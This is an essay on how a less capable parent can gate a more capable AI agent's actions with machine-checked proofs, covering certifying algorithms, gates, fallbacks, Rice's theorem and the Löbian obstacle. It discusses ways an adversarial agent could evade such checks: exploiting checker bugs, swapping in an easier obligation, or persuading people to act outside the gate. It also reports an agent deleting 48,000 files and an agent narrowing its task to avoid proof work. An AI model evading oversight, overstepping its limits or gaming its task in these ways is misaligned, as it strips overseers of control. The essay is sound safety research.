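# Checking the Safety of a Single Action Proposed by a More Capable Agent

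## Delegation to a more capable agent, and what a proof can offer

When a person or program delegates a task to an agent that reasons better than it does, somebody has to decide which of the agent's actions may go ahead. The agent proposes a payment, a command or a change to a file, and the delegator may be unable to follow the reasoning behind it. AI safety researchers have studied this problem since the early 2010s, first in mathematical logic and more recently in software that controls AI agents. One answer is to require the agent to prove that a particular action is safe, so that the less capable party only has to check the proof.

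The party that delegates is the parent, and the agent that receives the task and proposes actions is the child. Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, used these words more narrowly in conversation with Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. His parent was a program about to rewrite itself, and his child was the program it would become. The problem is wider than that, since a parent can also be a human. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) had already pointed out, in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, that an AI system may need to rely on more powerful peers as well as on its own successors.

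*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works through a case with two AI agents. A family's agent (the parent) hires a travel agency's agent (the child) to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The child may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the family's passport only to the consulate and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The family cannot look inside the child agent, and the agency earns a commission if it books a partner hotel. The family could also bind its own assistant to the same terms. The parent would then be a person, and the main worries would be honest mistakes and malicious emails that redirect the assistant.

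### Why the parent cannot simply predict the child

To decide whether to trust a smarter child, the parent has to reason from general facts about it, such as how it searches and what goal the search serves, because it cannot work out everything the child will do. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains that if the parent could work out the child's choice in every scenario, the child would be no smarter than the parent. Reasoning about a smarter agent without computing its actions in advance is called Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

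Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and this gave them good reason to expect moves that tended towards a win. That was enough for chess, where a bad move could at worst lose a game, but the same kind of reason would be weak support for letting an agent send a passport to an address it has just found in an email.

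Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* notes that an observer may already know the best play in a very simple and closed domain. A smarter agent then cannot surprise the observer, as in noughts and crosses. Most tasks worth delegating are too complex or open-ended for this.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an odd balance of power between an agent and the more intelligent successor it creates. Each has all the power in a sense, the first agent because it decides what successor to make and the successor because it is so much more intelligent. A parent with a veto over the child's actions is in much the same position. The veto is useful only if the parent can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

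Once the child has proposed an action, the parent only has to judge that action in one situation and no longer has to predict anything. The child could explain the action, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, observes that a fluent explanation doesn't verify any of the things safe delegation depends on. These include that the agent has understood the request, that current conditions permit the action, and that the environment will carry it out as assumed. A person could approve every action, but Ciliberto and colleagues think this defeats much of the purpose of delegating. They also conclude that training an agent to follow human values makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for markets in which people and AI systems hire one another, goes further and makes precise verification of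 the outcome a condition for delegating a task. The strictest evidence the child could offer for an action is a mathematical proof.

### Safety properties, proofs and checkers

To prove that an action is safe, we first need a safety property, which is the precise condition that an action or a state must satisfy to count as safe. In the travel case the property has three parts, one each for the budget, the passport and the hotels, and the budget part is the inequality *spent* ≤ 2000. A proof can't settle whether 2,000 euros is a sensible budget, or whether a rating of 7 captures what the family wants from a hotel. Kumar told Creighton that the technical problem is largely independent of what "safe" means, because a large part of it is getting an agent to do anything at all reliably as it becomes more capable.

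A formal theory has a language with exact rules for what counts as a sentence, a list of axioms (sentences accepted without proof), and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of the rules. For example, in arithmetic, let S mean "the number after", so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)), and take the axioms x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). Then 1 + 1 = 2 has a three-line proof.

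1. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), from the second axiom, with S(0) for x and 0 for y.
2. S(0) + 0 = S(0), from the first axiom.
3. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), from putting line 2 into line 1.

Proofs about payments or software are longer and use richer theories, but they have the same form. A checker is a small program that mechanically goes through a proof line by line and rejects it if any line breaks the rules. The verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof or how long they searched for it.

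A theory is sound if it proves only true statements, and a proof checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. The parent needs both to be sound. If the theory's axioms contradict one another, then in standard logic it proves every sentence, including "this payment is within budget", and even a sound checker will accept the proof. If the theory is sound but the checker has a bug, the checker may accept a proof with an invalid step.

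The parent has to bring its confidence in the theory from somewhere else. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that acts only on proofs in a theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and they are explicit that its guarantee holds only for someone who believes that the theorems of that theory are true. (By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot establish its own soundness in general, which causes trouble when the proposed action is to build another agent.)

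A sound check never passes a false claim, but it may well reject a true one, for instance when an action is safe but the child has failed to find a proof.

### Finding an answer and checking it

This can help a weaker parent only if checking a proof takes less skill than finding it. It often takes far less, as factoring shows.

In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), Pomerance recalls a school mathematics contest from around 1960 that gave contestants five minutes to factor 8051. The plain method is to try divisors up to the square root, which is about 90. Someone who tries only primes will fail 22 times before reaching 83, which divides 8051. A quicker way is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Pomerance spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, started dividing too late and missed the problem. Anyone who sees the answer can confirm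 it with one multiplication.

That multiplication is the same whether the factors came from trial division, the trick or a lucky guess, so it doesn't show how reliable the method is. A program that returns 83 and 97 might return nonsense for the next number, or might be a table with a single entry. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to factor 8051. Pomerance makes the same point about factoring in general, writing that claimed factors are so easy to check that one can get by "without proving a theorem that a method works in general".

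For large numbers, finding the factors takes far more work than checking them. In 1984 a Cray supercomputer took 32 hours to factor 2²⁵¹ − 1, which people had once estimated would take about 10²⁰ years with conventional machines and traditional search methods. Checking the result only requires multiplying the five factors together.

However, what the check establishes depends on the exact claim. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8051, but not that they are prime. If a program had wrongly reported that 8051 was prime, the recipient would have had nothing to multiply. For answers of that kind, the program has to provide something extra for the recipient to check.

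### Certifying algorithms

A certifying algorithm is designed to return evidence with every answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call this evidence a witness in *Certifying Algorithms*. The user supplies an input x, the program returns an output y and a witness w, and a separate checker accepts the three only if w shows that y is the right output for x.

One of their examples is the greatest common divisor, which for 15 and 21 is 3. It is easy to confirm that 3 divides both numbers, but that doesn't show that no larger number does. An extended version of Euclid's algorithm also returns two integers that combine the inputs into the answer: 3 = 3 × 15 − 2 × 21. Any common divisor of 15 and 21 must divide the right-hand side, and therefore 3, so it can't be larger than 3. A faulty program that answered 1 could not produce such a witness, because every integer combination of 15 and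 21 is a multiple of 3.

The idea became a principle of software design because of a bug. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher ran LEDA, a library of algorithms, which in 1991 gained a test for whether a graph (a set of points with lines between them) can be drawn on a page without any lines crossing. The algorithm behind the test was well known to be correct. In 1993 a researcher sent them a drawing, without crossings, of a graph that the program had classed as impossible to draw that way. It took them some days to find the programming error. They decided that the program should not just answer yes or no, but justify each answer in a way the user could easily check. For a "yes" it already returned a layout without crossings. For a "no" they made it return a part of the graph with one of the two patterns that make such a layout impossible. Their first version was slower than the old test, because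 its running time grew with the square of the graph's size rather than in proportion to it. They later developed a faster version.

A user of the LEDA test needs to know only that a graph containing one of those patterns cannot be drawn flat. This is much easier to prove than the famous theorem that every graph that cannot be drawn flat contains one. The checker therefore requires less mathematics than the program, which is what a parent wants when its child knows more than it does. If the checker accepts, the answer is correct even if the program is secret or someone has tampered with it. McConnell and colleagues stress that acceptance shows only that the program worked on this input, not that it will work on others.

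They also warn that anyone checking a sorting program must compare the list it returns with an untouched copy of the original, as well as confirm that the returned list is in order. Otherwise the program could pass by returning some other sorted list. A parent faces the same danger if the child can influence the wording of the statement it has to prove.

### The parts of the check

An agent's output is an action, and the safety of an action depends on its effects on the world. The check therefore starts with the obligation, the exact statement that the child must prove before the action may run. Suppose the travel agent has committed 900 euros for a first night and now proposes a second at no more than 900 euros, fees included. The budget obligation is 900 + 900 ≤ 2000, which is true. If it then proposes a third night at the same price, the obligation becomes 1800 + 900 ≤ 2000, which is false,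 so the child cannot prove it in a sound theory, however capable it is.

To write such a statement, the parent needs an action model, which describes all the effects the action may have. Omitting an effect can be harmful. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, gives the cause. A junction is a folder entry that points to another folder, so a deletion that follows one can destroy files outside the folder named in the command. A proof based on an action model that omits junctions could be valid and still not protect those files.

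The child must then produce the proof, and may use its own reasoning, an automated prover or help from another system. The checker compares the proof with the obligation and accepts or rejects it.

The check also needs a gate, a mechanism that executes an action only after its check has succeeded, because a verdict alone does not stop an action. Ciliberto and colleagues, who build on an older technique called proof-carrying code, place the gate between the child and all of its tools, so the child has no other way to act on anything the contract protects.

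The last part is the fallback action, which is what happens when no acceptable proof arrives. In the travel case, nothing runs, and the child receives the reason for the rejection and can try again. Fallenstein and Soares likewise suggest "do nothing" as a starting point because it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. Doing nothing is a reasonable default for a hotel booking, but it could be the most dangerous choice for a car already moving at speed, so the parent would have to choose a better fallback before the journey began.

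## Certifying an agent and certifying one of its actions

The family in the travel case can ask for evidence about the agent it hires, or for evidence about each booking the agent proposes. Let π stand for the child's policy, the rule that leads from any situation s to the action π(s) that the child proposes there. Evidence about the agent is a system certificate, and evidence about a booking is an action certificate. They support these two claims:

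- System certificate: for every situation s, the action π(s) is safe in s.
- Action certificate: action a is safe in situation s.

The first claim is about π, so proving it requires a description of how the child chooses its actions. If the child runs on a large language model, that means describing billions of numerical parameters and what the model computes with them. The second claim is only about a and s. To prove it, the child needs the safety property and an action model, but not a description of its own goals or methods. An honest travel agent and a corrupt one that propose the same hotel at the same price would have to prove the same thing.

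The action claim usually contains implicit quantifiers. A payment can have several outcomes, and the agent may not see every fact about the situation. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require a proof that covers every state consistent with what the agent can see, and every outcome the action model allows from each of those states. The claim still covers only the effects of one payment, not everything the child might ever do.

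A system certificate can be turned into action certificates by applying its general claim to the present situation and adding the fact that the child proposed action *a* there. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, describes this step for compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. An action certificate can't be turned into a system certificate, because a proof that one booking is within budget doesn't show whether the next one is.

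Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wanted to certify both agents and their actions. They proposed that even an inscrutable AI should have to prove its recommended actions safe, because others can check such proofs whether or not the AI is aligned. They also wanted powerful AI systems to consist of code with its own proof. They expected that most of this code would not be neural networks, because the workings of language models looked too messy to verify easily.

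### What the two certificates cost

Compilers are a good comparison because researchers have built both kinds of certificate for them. Leroy's verified compiler comes with a proof that any code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. The alternative is to leave the compiler unverified and check each output against its source. In one version, called credible compilation, the compiler must supply a proof with each output.

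In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) measured the difference in effort. He supervised Claude Code as it wrote three optimisations, compiler steps that simplify a program without changing its behaviour. The agent wrote each one twice, first with a certificate for every run and then with a single proof for all runs. The table gives the time the agent spent working or exchanging messages with him.

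| Optimisation | Certificate for every run | One proof for all runs | Lines of proof added for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing code that can never run | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 4,348 |
| Removing assignments that nothing reads | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 8,158 |
| Replacing variables with constants | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 6,131 |

Rinard puts the difference at roughly a factor of ten. The factor falls to between 3.5 and 4.3 if one counts the work on the checker, which all the optimisations share. While working on the full proofs, the agent also repeatedly tried to narrow the optimisation so that it would have less to prove.

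Certificates add running time because one has to be checked every time the optimisation runs. On the benchmark that took longest to compile, checking the certificate for the third optimisation took about 16 times as long as the optimisation itself. The fully verified version took almost ten times as long as the optimisation, the certificate and the check put together, because the agent had chosen less efficient methods that were easier to prove correct. On some smaller benchmarks, the verified version was faster.

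This is a single project with one supervisor, and it probably understates the gap for AI agents. A compiler optimisation is at most about a thousand lines of readable code with an exact definition of correctness. Someone trying to prove a general claim about a neural network would have neither readable code nor an exact definition of correctness to start from.

### What only a system certificate gives

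A parent with a system certificate knows, before the child proposes anything, how the child will behave in every situation the certificate covers. This matters if the parent must commit itself early. With action certificates, the family learns that a booking is acceptable only when the agent proposes it.

Certifying an agent can also guarantee that something useful will happen. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that combines the two approaches. Its basic translation from source code to assembly code is verified in full, and its optimisations use certificates. If a certificate fails, the compiler discards that optimisation and keeps the correct but slower program. If the basic translation had also relied on certificates, Rinard could not have proved that the compiler always produces an output, because the checker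 might reject a certificate. A parent could do the same by certifying a simple fallback once and then checking the child's cleverer proposals one at a time.

This promise needs a separate proof. Leroy points out that a compiler that reports an error on every program is useless but still satisfies his definition of a verified compiler. Similarly, an agent that never does anything could easily be certified as safe.

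Finally, a system certificate can cover actions that the child never submits for checking. Suppose the travel agent persuades a member of the family to pay a bill by bank transfer. The transfer doesn't go through the gate, so no action certificate applies to it. A claim about everything the agent does would cover the persuasion, provided that messages to people counted as actions.

### A general claim about the child behind a gate

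The parent can get a claim about every situation without describing the child, if the claim is about the child and the gate together. Define a new policy π′ as follows:

π′(s) = π(s) if the check of π(s) in s succeeds, and the fallback action otherwise.

If the check is sound and the fallback is safe, then π′(s) is safe in every s. The proof has two cases and works for any π. Leroy proves the equivalent theorem for compilers, that an unverified compiler followed by a verified check of its output is itself a verified compiler. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their contract's constraints hold throughout execution for any sequence of requests and proofs, including those from a malicious agent. They make assumptions about the checker, the action models and the execution system, but none about the agent.

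Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, tested a gate of this kind on systems that control energy use. One language model with 12 billion parameters, which proposed actions for a battery, broke the constraints in 98% of episodes when its proposals ran unchecked. The gate blocked all of its violations. The researchers then built an adversary that used exact knowledge of the gate to plan every step and cause as many violations as possible. It caused violations in every episode without the gate and in none with it. Under this attack, the gated system handed every decision to a slower trusted solver, so it saved no time. The guarantee assumes that the solver can always find a permissible action.

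### Rice's theorem

Several authors have argued that mathematics rules out safety certificates for general AI. They usually start from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether that program has it.

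The proof for a safety property is short. Suppose that some procedure could decide, for any program, whether it ever sends the family's passport to a stranger. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It simulates M on w, without letting M send anything.
2. If the simulation finishes, it sends the passport to a stranger.

The new program is dangerous if M halts on w, and harmless if M runs forever. We could therefore use the procedure to determine whether any given program halts on any given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

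*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary general-purpose system is aligned. That is correct, but the theorem applies to procedures that must succeed on every program, and it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular one. A program that prints 0 and stops is provably harmless. Leroy's compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness, although no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary compiler is correct. Its developers could also choose to write a compiler that they were able to prove things about. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out doing the same for a large neural network, though it may be hopeless for other reasons.

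The theorem also applies to single actions. The child may propose "run this program", and the program may be the one that simulates M. Deciding whether that one action is safe is then as hard as deciding whether M halts. Leroy likewise notes that checking one compiled program against one source program is undecidable in general. The claim in an action certificate is much smaller than the claim in a system certificate, but no algorithm can settle every such claim.

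### An accurate checker must sometimes abstain

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a related result about a single program running on a single input. The paper calls a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A system is trusted if people assume it is accurate, and it reasons at human level if it can solve every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. The paper proves that no system can have all three properties.

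Let A be an accurate system that answers questions about whether programs halt. The construction goes like this:

1. Write a program that takes another program as input and asks A whether that program halts when it runs on its own code.
2. If A answers "does not halt", the new program stops at once. Otherwise it loops forever.
3. Run the new program on its own code. If A answered "does not halt", the program would stop and A would have made a false claim. An accurate A therefore can't give this answer.
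4. It follows that the program loops forever. Anyone who trusts A can work this out, but A itself has to abstain.

The problem remains even with a time limit. Panigrahy and Sharan show that for any limit T, there is a program that doesn't halt within T steps, and people who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A must answer "don't know" if A runs for slightly less time than T. The short proofs all rely on A being accurate.

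This result is only a small problem for a gate, which can treat "don't know" as a refusal and remain both accurate and trusted. It then lacks the third property, because it will refuse some harmless programs that a person could have approved. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their results describe the worst case, and that such a system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their hard cases are programs that call the checker on themselves, so a parent that never needs its child to run such programs loses nothing by refusing them.

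### Testing, supervisors and rewriting

Gumbau Mezquita adds several arguments to Rice's theorem. One is that no verifier of general AI can be sound, complete (able to certify every system that is in fact safe) and tractable at the same time. The paper then considers a system that must attach a proof of safety before it acts. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the verifier stays fast in this arrangement but that some safe actions are ruled out because their proofs are too complex, which is the same trade-off a gate makes.

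Another argument concerns verifiers that approve a system if its behaviour looks correct on a finite set of inputs. For any such verifier, one can write a program that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is a serious problem for testing, but it doesn't affect someone who reads the code and proves something about it, as one can for the program that prints 0 on every input. It also matters less for a gate, which examines every action that passes through it, including those in situations nobody thought to test.

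Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only another general AI could adequately supervise a general AI, so the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on. The premise is that a supervisor has to assess everything the other system might do. A proof checker doesn't attempt this, so it can remain a small program however capable the child becomes.

The last argument is about systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rewriting steps, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the step will preserve its safety status, and infers that this holds even when we already know that the present program is safe. The inference doesn't follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rewriting step produces a program that gives no output for any input except possibly 0. If we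 know that the present program is safe, we also know that its successor won't be, so an algorithm that always answers "not preserved" is always right. For other rewriting steps, the question is undecidable even with this knowledge, but a system could still require a proof about the particular rewrite it is considering.

### Soundness without completeness

When a sound gate refuses a safe action, the parent loses whatever that action would have achieved. A gate that was also complete would never refuse a safe action, but the impossibility results show that no algorithm can be both sound and complete for every action. A gate only has to be sound. Leroy writes that checks of compiled code "must err on the side of caution" and reject whatever they cannot establish.

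This leaves the parent free to choose demanding safety properties. Ciliberto and colleagues contrast their gate with a policy engine, a program that decides by itself whether to allow an action. A policy engine can enforce only rules simple enough to decide on the spot. A proof checker only has to decide whether the supplied proof establishes the obligation, not whether the obligation is true, so the obligation can be any precise statement.

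The child can also adapt to the gate. Suppose its script has a loop that might never end, and it can't prove that the script leaves other files alone. It may be able to rewrite the script so the loop runs at most 100 times, then prove that the new script leaves other files alone by checking each case. Undecidable programs still exist, but the child seldom has to propose one.

We shouldn't treat a refusal as evidence that the action is dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that since computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must be one that somebody can violate. This is right in principle for a fully described finite system, because checking every state would count as a proof, but that proof might be far too long for anyone to write down. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has finitely many positions but far too many to search. The action model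 may also allow outcomes that would never occur, and then the child can't prove the obligation even though the action would have been harmless.

We can't tell from any of this how often a gate will refuse. A gate that refuses everything is still sound, so we have to measure a gate's usefulness by trying it on real tasks.

### Complexity and the limits of proof

Hasan (2026) offers a different argument for attaching proofs to single actions in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because very few such records can be reproduced by a much shorter program.

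Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as a single string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies. He assumes that compliant strings are plentiful, meaning that for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m comply. There are fewer than 2^(m−d) strings with complexity below m − d, so at least one compliant string of length m has complexity m − d or more.

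His theorem is that a sound theory T can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. Suppose it could, for arbitrarily large n. Then we could write a program that goes through the proofs in T until it finds one for a statement of this form, and prints the x in that statement. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus n itself, which takes about log n digits, so for large n it is shorter than n. But T is sound, so K(x) really is greater than n and no program that short can output x, which is a contradiction.

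Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant instances whose complexity exceeds a given bound, but this doesn't follow from the proof. The proof never uses the compliance property P. Without P(x), it reduces to Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem that a theory can't prove that particular strings have very high complexity. A theory that can't prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" may still prove P(x) easily.

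Half of the strings of every length comply with the policy "x ends in 0", so Hasan's assumption holds with d = 1. We can prove that a particular string complies by looking at its last digit. This works just as well for a million coin tosses followed by a 0 as for a million zeros, so one simple verifier can certify every compliant instance, whatever its complexity. Similarly, adding a random thousand-digit reference number to a booking makes its description much more complex, but the obligation for the travel budget is still 900 + 900 ≤ 2000.

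Some policies do have compliant instances that a given sound theory can't certify, because no program can list all the strings that comply with the policy. If a sound theory could prove every true instance of P, a program could produce that list by going through the theory's proofs. For the policy "program x never sends the passport to a stranger", the list would give us a way to solve the halting problem, so any given sound theory must lack a proof for some harmless programs.

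Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof to each instance. However, the theory contains no proof for the instances that cause the trouble. A verifier with unlimited time could find the proofs for all the others by searching, so within a fixed theory, an attached proof doesn't extend what the parent could certify in principle. It does save the parent the search, which perhaps only the child can do. The child might offer a proof in a stronger theory, but the parent would then need a reason to trust that theory.

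## Why the parent should check the action: the suggester and the verifier

If the child writes its proof in a theory that the parent already trusts, the parent needs no further reason to accept the result. Fallenstein and Soares based their suggester-verifier architecture for agents on this fact. The suggester, which is the child here, looks for good actions and for proofs about them. The verifier checks the proofs for the parent and decides what runs. Kumar and Fallenstein describe the suggester as "sophisticated, untrusted code" and the verifier as "simple, trustworthy code".

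### How the architecture works

The agent makes one observation o and then takes one action a. The design has four ingredients:

- EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. It is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The fallback policy gives a default action, fallback(o), for every observation.
- T is a formal theory, such as ZFC.
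- The suggester is a program that takes o and returns either an error or an action with a supposed proof in T.

The agent then follows these steps:

1. Run the suggester on o.
2. If it returns an action a and a proof, check whether the proof is a valid proof in T of EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).
3. If so, execute a. Otherwise, execute fallback(o).

The inequality in step 2, which Fallenstein and Soares call the target theorem, is the obligation for this action. The verifier works it out without the suggester's help. In Kumar and Fallenstein's short program for the architecture, the checking function receives the observation, the default, the proposed command and the proof, but no statement of what the proof should show. The suggester therefore can't substitute an easier statement.

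The suggester and the fallback policy have to be programs that run, but EU only needs a definition in the language of T, and nobody has to calculate its value. The design assumes that the suggester eventually returns something. A real suggester might search forever, and then not even the fallback would run, so a practical version needs a deadline.

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, writes the target theorem as a comparison of two expectations:

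E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := fallback(o))]

Here U is the utility of the outcome, and "do" means we work out what would follow from the action without treating the choice as evidence about what came before it. Suppose agents usually give up a hotel reservation when they hear that the hotel is about to close. Without the "do", giving up a reservation would count as evidence that the hotel was closing. The expectation also has to allow for actions that don't work as intended. Soares mentions cosmic rays, unexpected failures and interference from other agents.

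### Two proposals for a hotel

Suppose the family already has a reservation at an adequate hotel. The fallback is to keep it, which is worth 0.60. The child proposes to give it up and request a room at a better hotel. The request succeeds with probability 0.9, and the stay is then worth 0.8. If it fails, the family has nowhere to sleep, which is worth 0. The proof is short:

1. EU(o, a) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0, from the definition of EU.
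2. EU(o, a) = 0.72, by arithmetic.
3. EU(o, fallback(o)) = 0.60, from the definition of EU.
4. EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)), because 0.72 ≥ 0.60.

The verifier accepts the proof and the request goes ahead.

Suppose the child proposes a luxury hotel instead. A stay there is worth 1, but the request succeeds with probability only 0.5, so its expected utility is 0.50. The target theorem, 0.50 ≥ 0.60, is false, so a sound theory cannot prove it. The child could write a proof that assumes a probability of 0.7, but the checker would reject it because that assumption doesn't follow from the definition of EU. If the child has good evidence for 0.7, the parent may want to revise the definition, but it should decide that separately from the check.

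The verifier may also refuse a good proposal. Suppose the definition gives the better hotel's probability only as the result of a long calculation from past bookings. The child can skip the full calculation if it can prove that the probability is at least 0.75, since that gives at least 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. If it can only prove that the probability is at least 0.7, the result is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the family keeps its old reservation even if the full calculation would have given a probability of 0.9.

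The accepted proposal leaves the family with a one-in-ten chance of having nowhere to sleep. Expected utility allows this because it averages over outcomes. If the family can't accept that risk, it needs a different obligation, such as that the probability of having no room is at most 0.01. It could also require a room in every possible outcome, as Ciliberto and colleagues require their contracts to hold in every outcome. Either rule would block the proposal worth 0.72 without changing the rest of the architecture.

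### Replaying a proof

When the verifier accepts a proof, the parent has gone through the same lines that the child wrote, using only axioms and rules it already accepts. It has therefore derived the target theorem in its own theory, just as if it had found the proof itself. The parent doesn't have to reason that the action is safe because the child has proved it, and none of the lines needs to mention the child.

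Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, gives the logic behind this for Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let m be a particular number that encodes a list of sentences, and write m : φ for "m is a proof of φ in PA". For every m and every sentence φ, PA proves

m : φ → φ

This is called explicit reflection. Kurt Gödel noticed it in 1938, in a lecture that remained unpublished until 1995. The argument has two cases:

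- If m is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and so it also proves that m : φ implies φ.
- If m is not a proof of φ, then PA can establish this by going through m line by line. It therefore proves that m : φ is false, and a false statement implies anything.

The notation □φ means "there is a proof of φ in PA". Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove the similar-looking general principle □φ → φ only for sentences φ that PA already proves. If φ is 0 = 1, the principle amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove unless it is inconsistent.

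*On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification* (Artemov, 1999) describes a theory that shows why the difference between a proof and a proof that one exists matters. The theory is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this theory is too, because PA can't refute the added axiom. The theory proves that it contains a proof of 0 = 1, although no such proof exists. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it also proves that it contains a proof of 1800 + 900 ≤ 2000. A parent that used this theory and accepted a proof that a proof exists would approve a third hotel night that breaks the family's budget. If the parent required the actual proof, it would never receive one, because the theory proves the inequality false and, being consistent, can't also prove it true.

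A parent that must approve the child in advance has no proofs to check yet. It may know that the child will act only on proofs, but it needs the general principle that whatever the child proves is true to conclude that those actions will be safe. This is the Löbian obstacle, which matters most when the proposed action is to build or rewrite an agent.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements the general principle "if φ is provable, then φ" for higher-order logic, a formal theory that several proof-checking programs use. The implementation assumes the existence of an infinite set so large that ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that it exists. Even with this assumption, the outer copy of the logic can apply the principle to proofs in the inner copy, but the inner copy can't use the same assumption to apply it to another copy. A parent can replay a proof about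 a hotel booking without the principle or the assumption.

*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, usefully concludes that an agent can leave proving things to subordinates with more computing power, because a valid proof in the agent's own logic is acceptable from any source. The post's author adds in the comments that the subordinate could even reason in an inconsistent theory, provided the proofs it hands over are valid in the agent's logic. The post is mistaken, however, in concluding that this dissolves the Löbian obstacle, because, as a commenter pointed out, the obstacle is about trusting proofs before seeing them.

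A parent can replay any number of proofs without being able to prove that the child is safe in general. Artemov's 2025 paper studies an arrangement of this kind, called a selector proof, which consists of a program that produces a proof of F(n) for every number n and a proof in PA that the program always succeeds. By explicit reflection, PA then proves each F(n) separately, but it may still be unable to prove "for all n, F(n)". For example, let F(n) be "n is not a proof of 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, it can prove this for each n by examining n, but it cannot prove the general statement, which is PA's own consistency. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) uses explicit reflection to show that accepting selector proofs adds no new theorems to PA. So a parent could approve a thousand of the child's actions, each with its own proof, without having to strengthen its theory.

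### What the parent still has to trust

The parent still has to trust the theory, the checker and the definition of EU.

Artemov assumes in his 1999 paper that we can't be more confident in a verified fact than in the system that verified it. For the simplest obligations, though, we can trust a proof as long as the theory is consistent. For example, 1800 + 900 ≤ 2000 is false, and the theory can prove this by calculation, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved the inequality. Artemov gives this argument for statements of the form "t is a proof of φ", and it works for any claim that a finite calculation can settle. Consistency is not enough for some claims about infinitely many cases. If PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it gives a theory that is also consistent, but that theory falsely proves that PA contains a proof of a contradiction.

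The checker can be small. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python program that can check any proof in ZFC. However, even a short checker depends on much longer programs. *Formal proof and trust* (Miller, 2019) points out that anyone who relies on a formal proof also relies on the software that reads and displays it, the compiler, the run-time system and the hardware, all of which are known to have faults. These faults are a bigger worry if the child can look for them and write a proof that exploits one than if they only cause errors by accident.

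The checker must also check the proof against the right statement. Pollack asked in 1997 how someone could come to believe Fermat's Last Theorem from nothing but computer files containing a supposed proof. A recipient who trusts the logic still has to work out what the files contain. In a discussion among users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Rute (2025) suggested that one party write the theorem, an untrusted agent supply the proof, and the checker confirm that the agent has proved the same theorem. In a later discussion about AI-written proofs, users wanted to read only a short file with the theorem and its definitions instead of thousands of lines of proof. Böving (2025) warned that it would be an easy mistake to generate that file automatically from an untrusted source such as an AI.

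The definition of EU has to capture what the parent values and describe the relevant part of the world well enough. No proof in T can establish that it does either.

### What the child's word is worth

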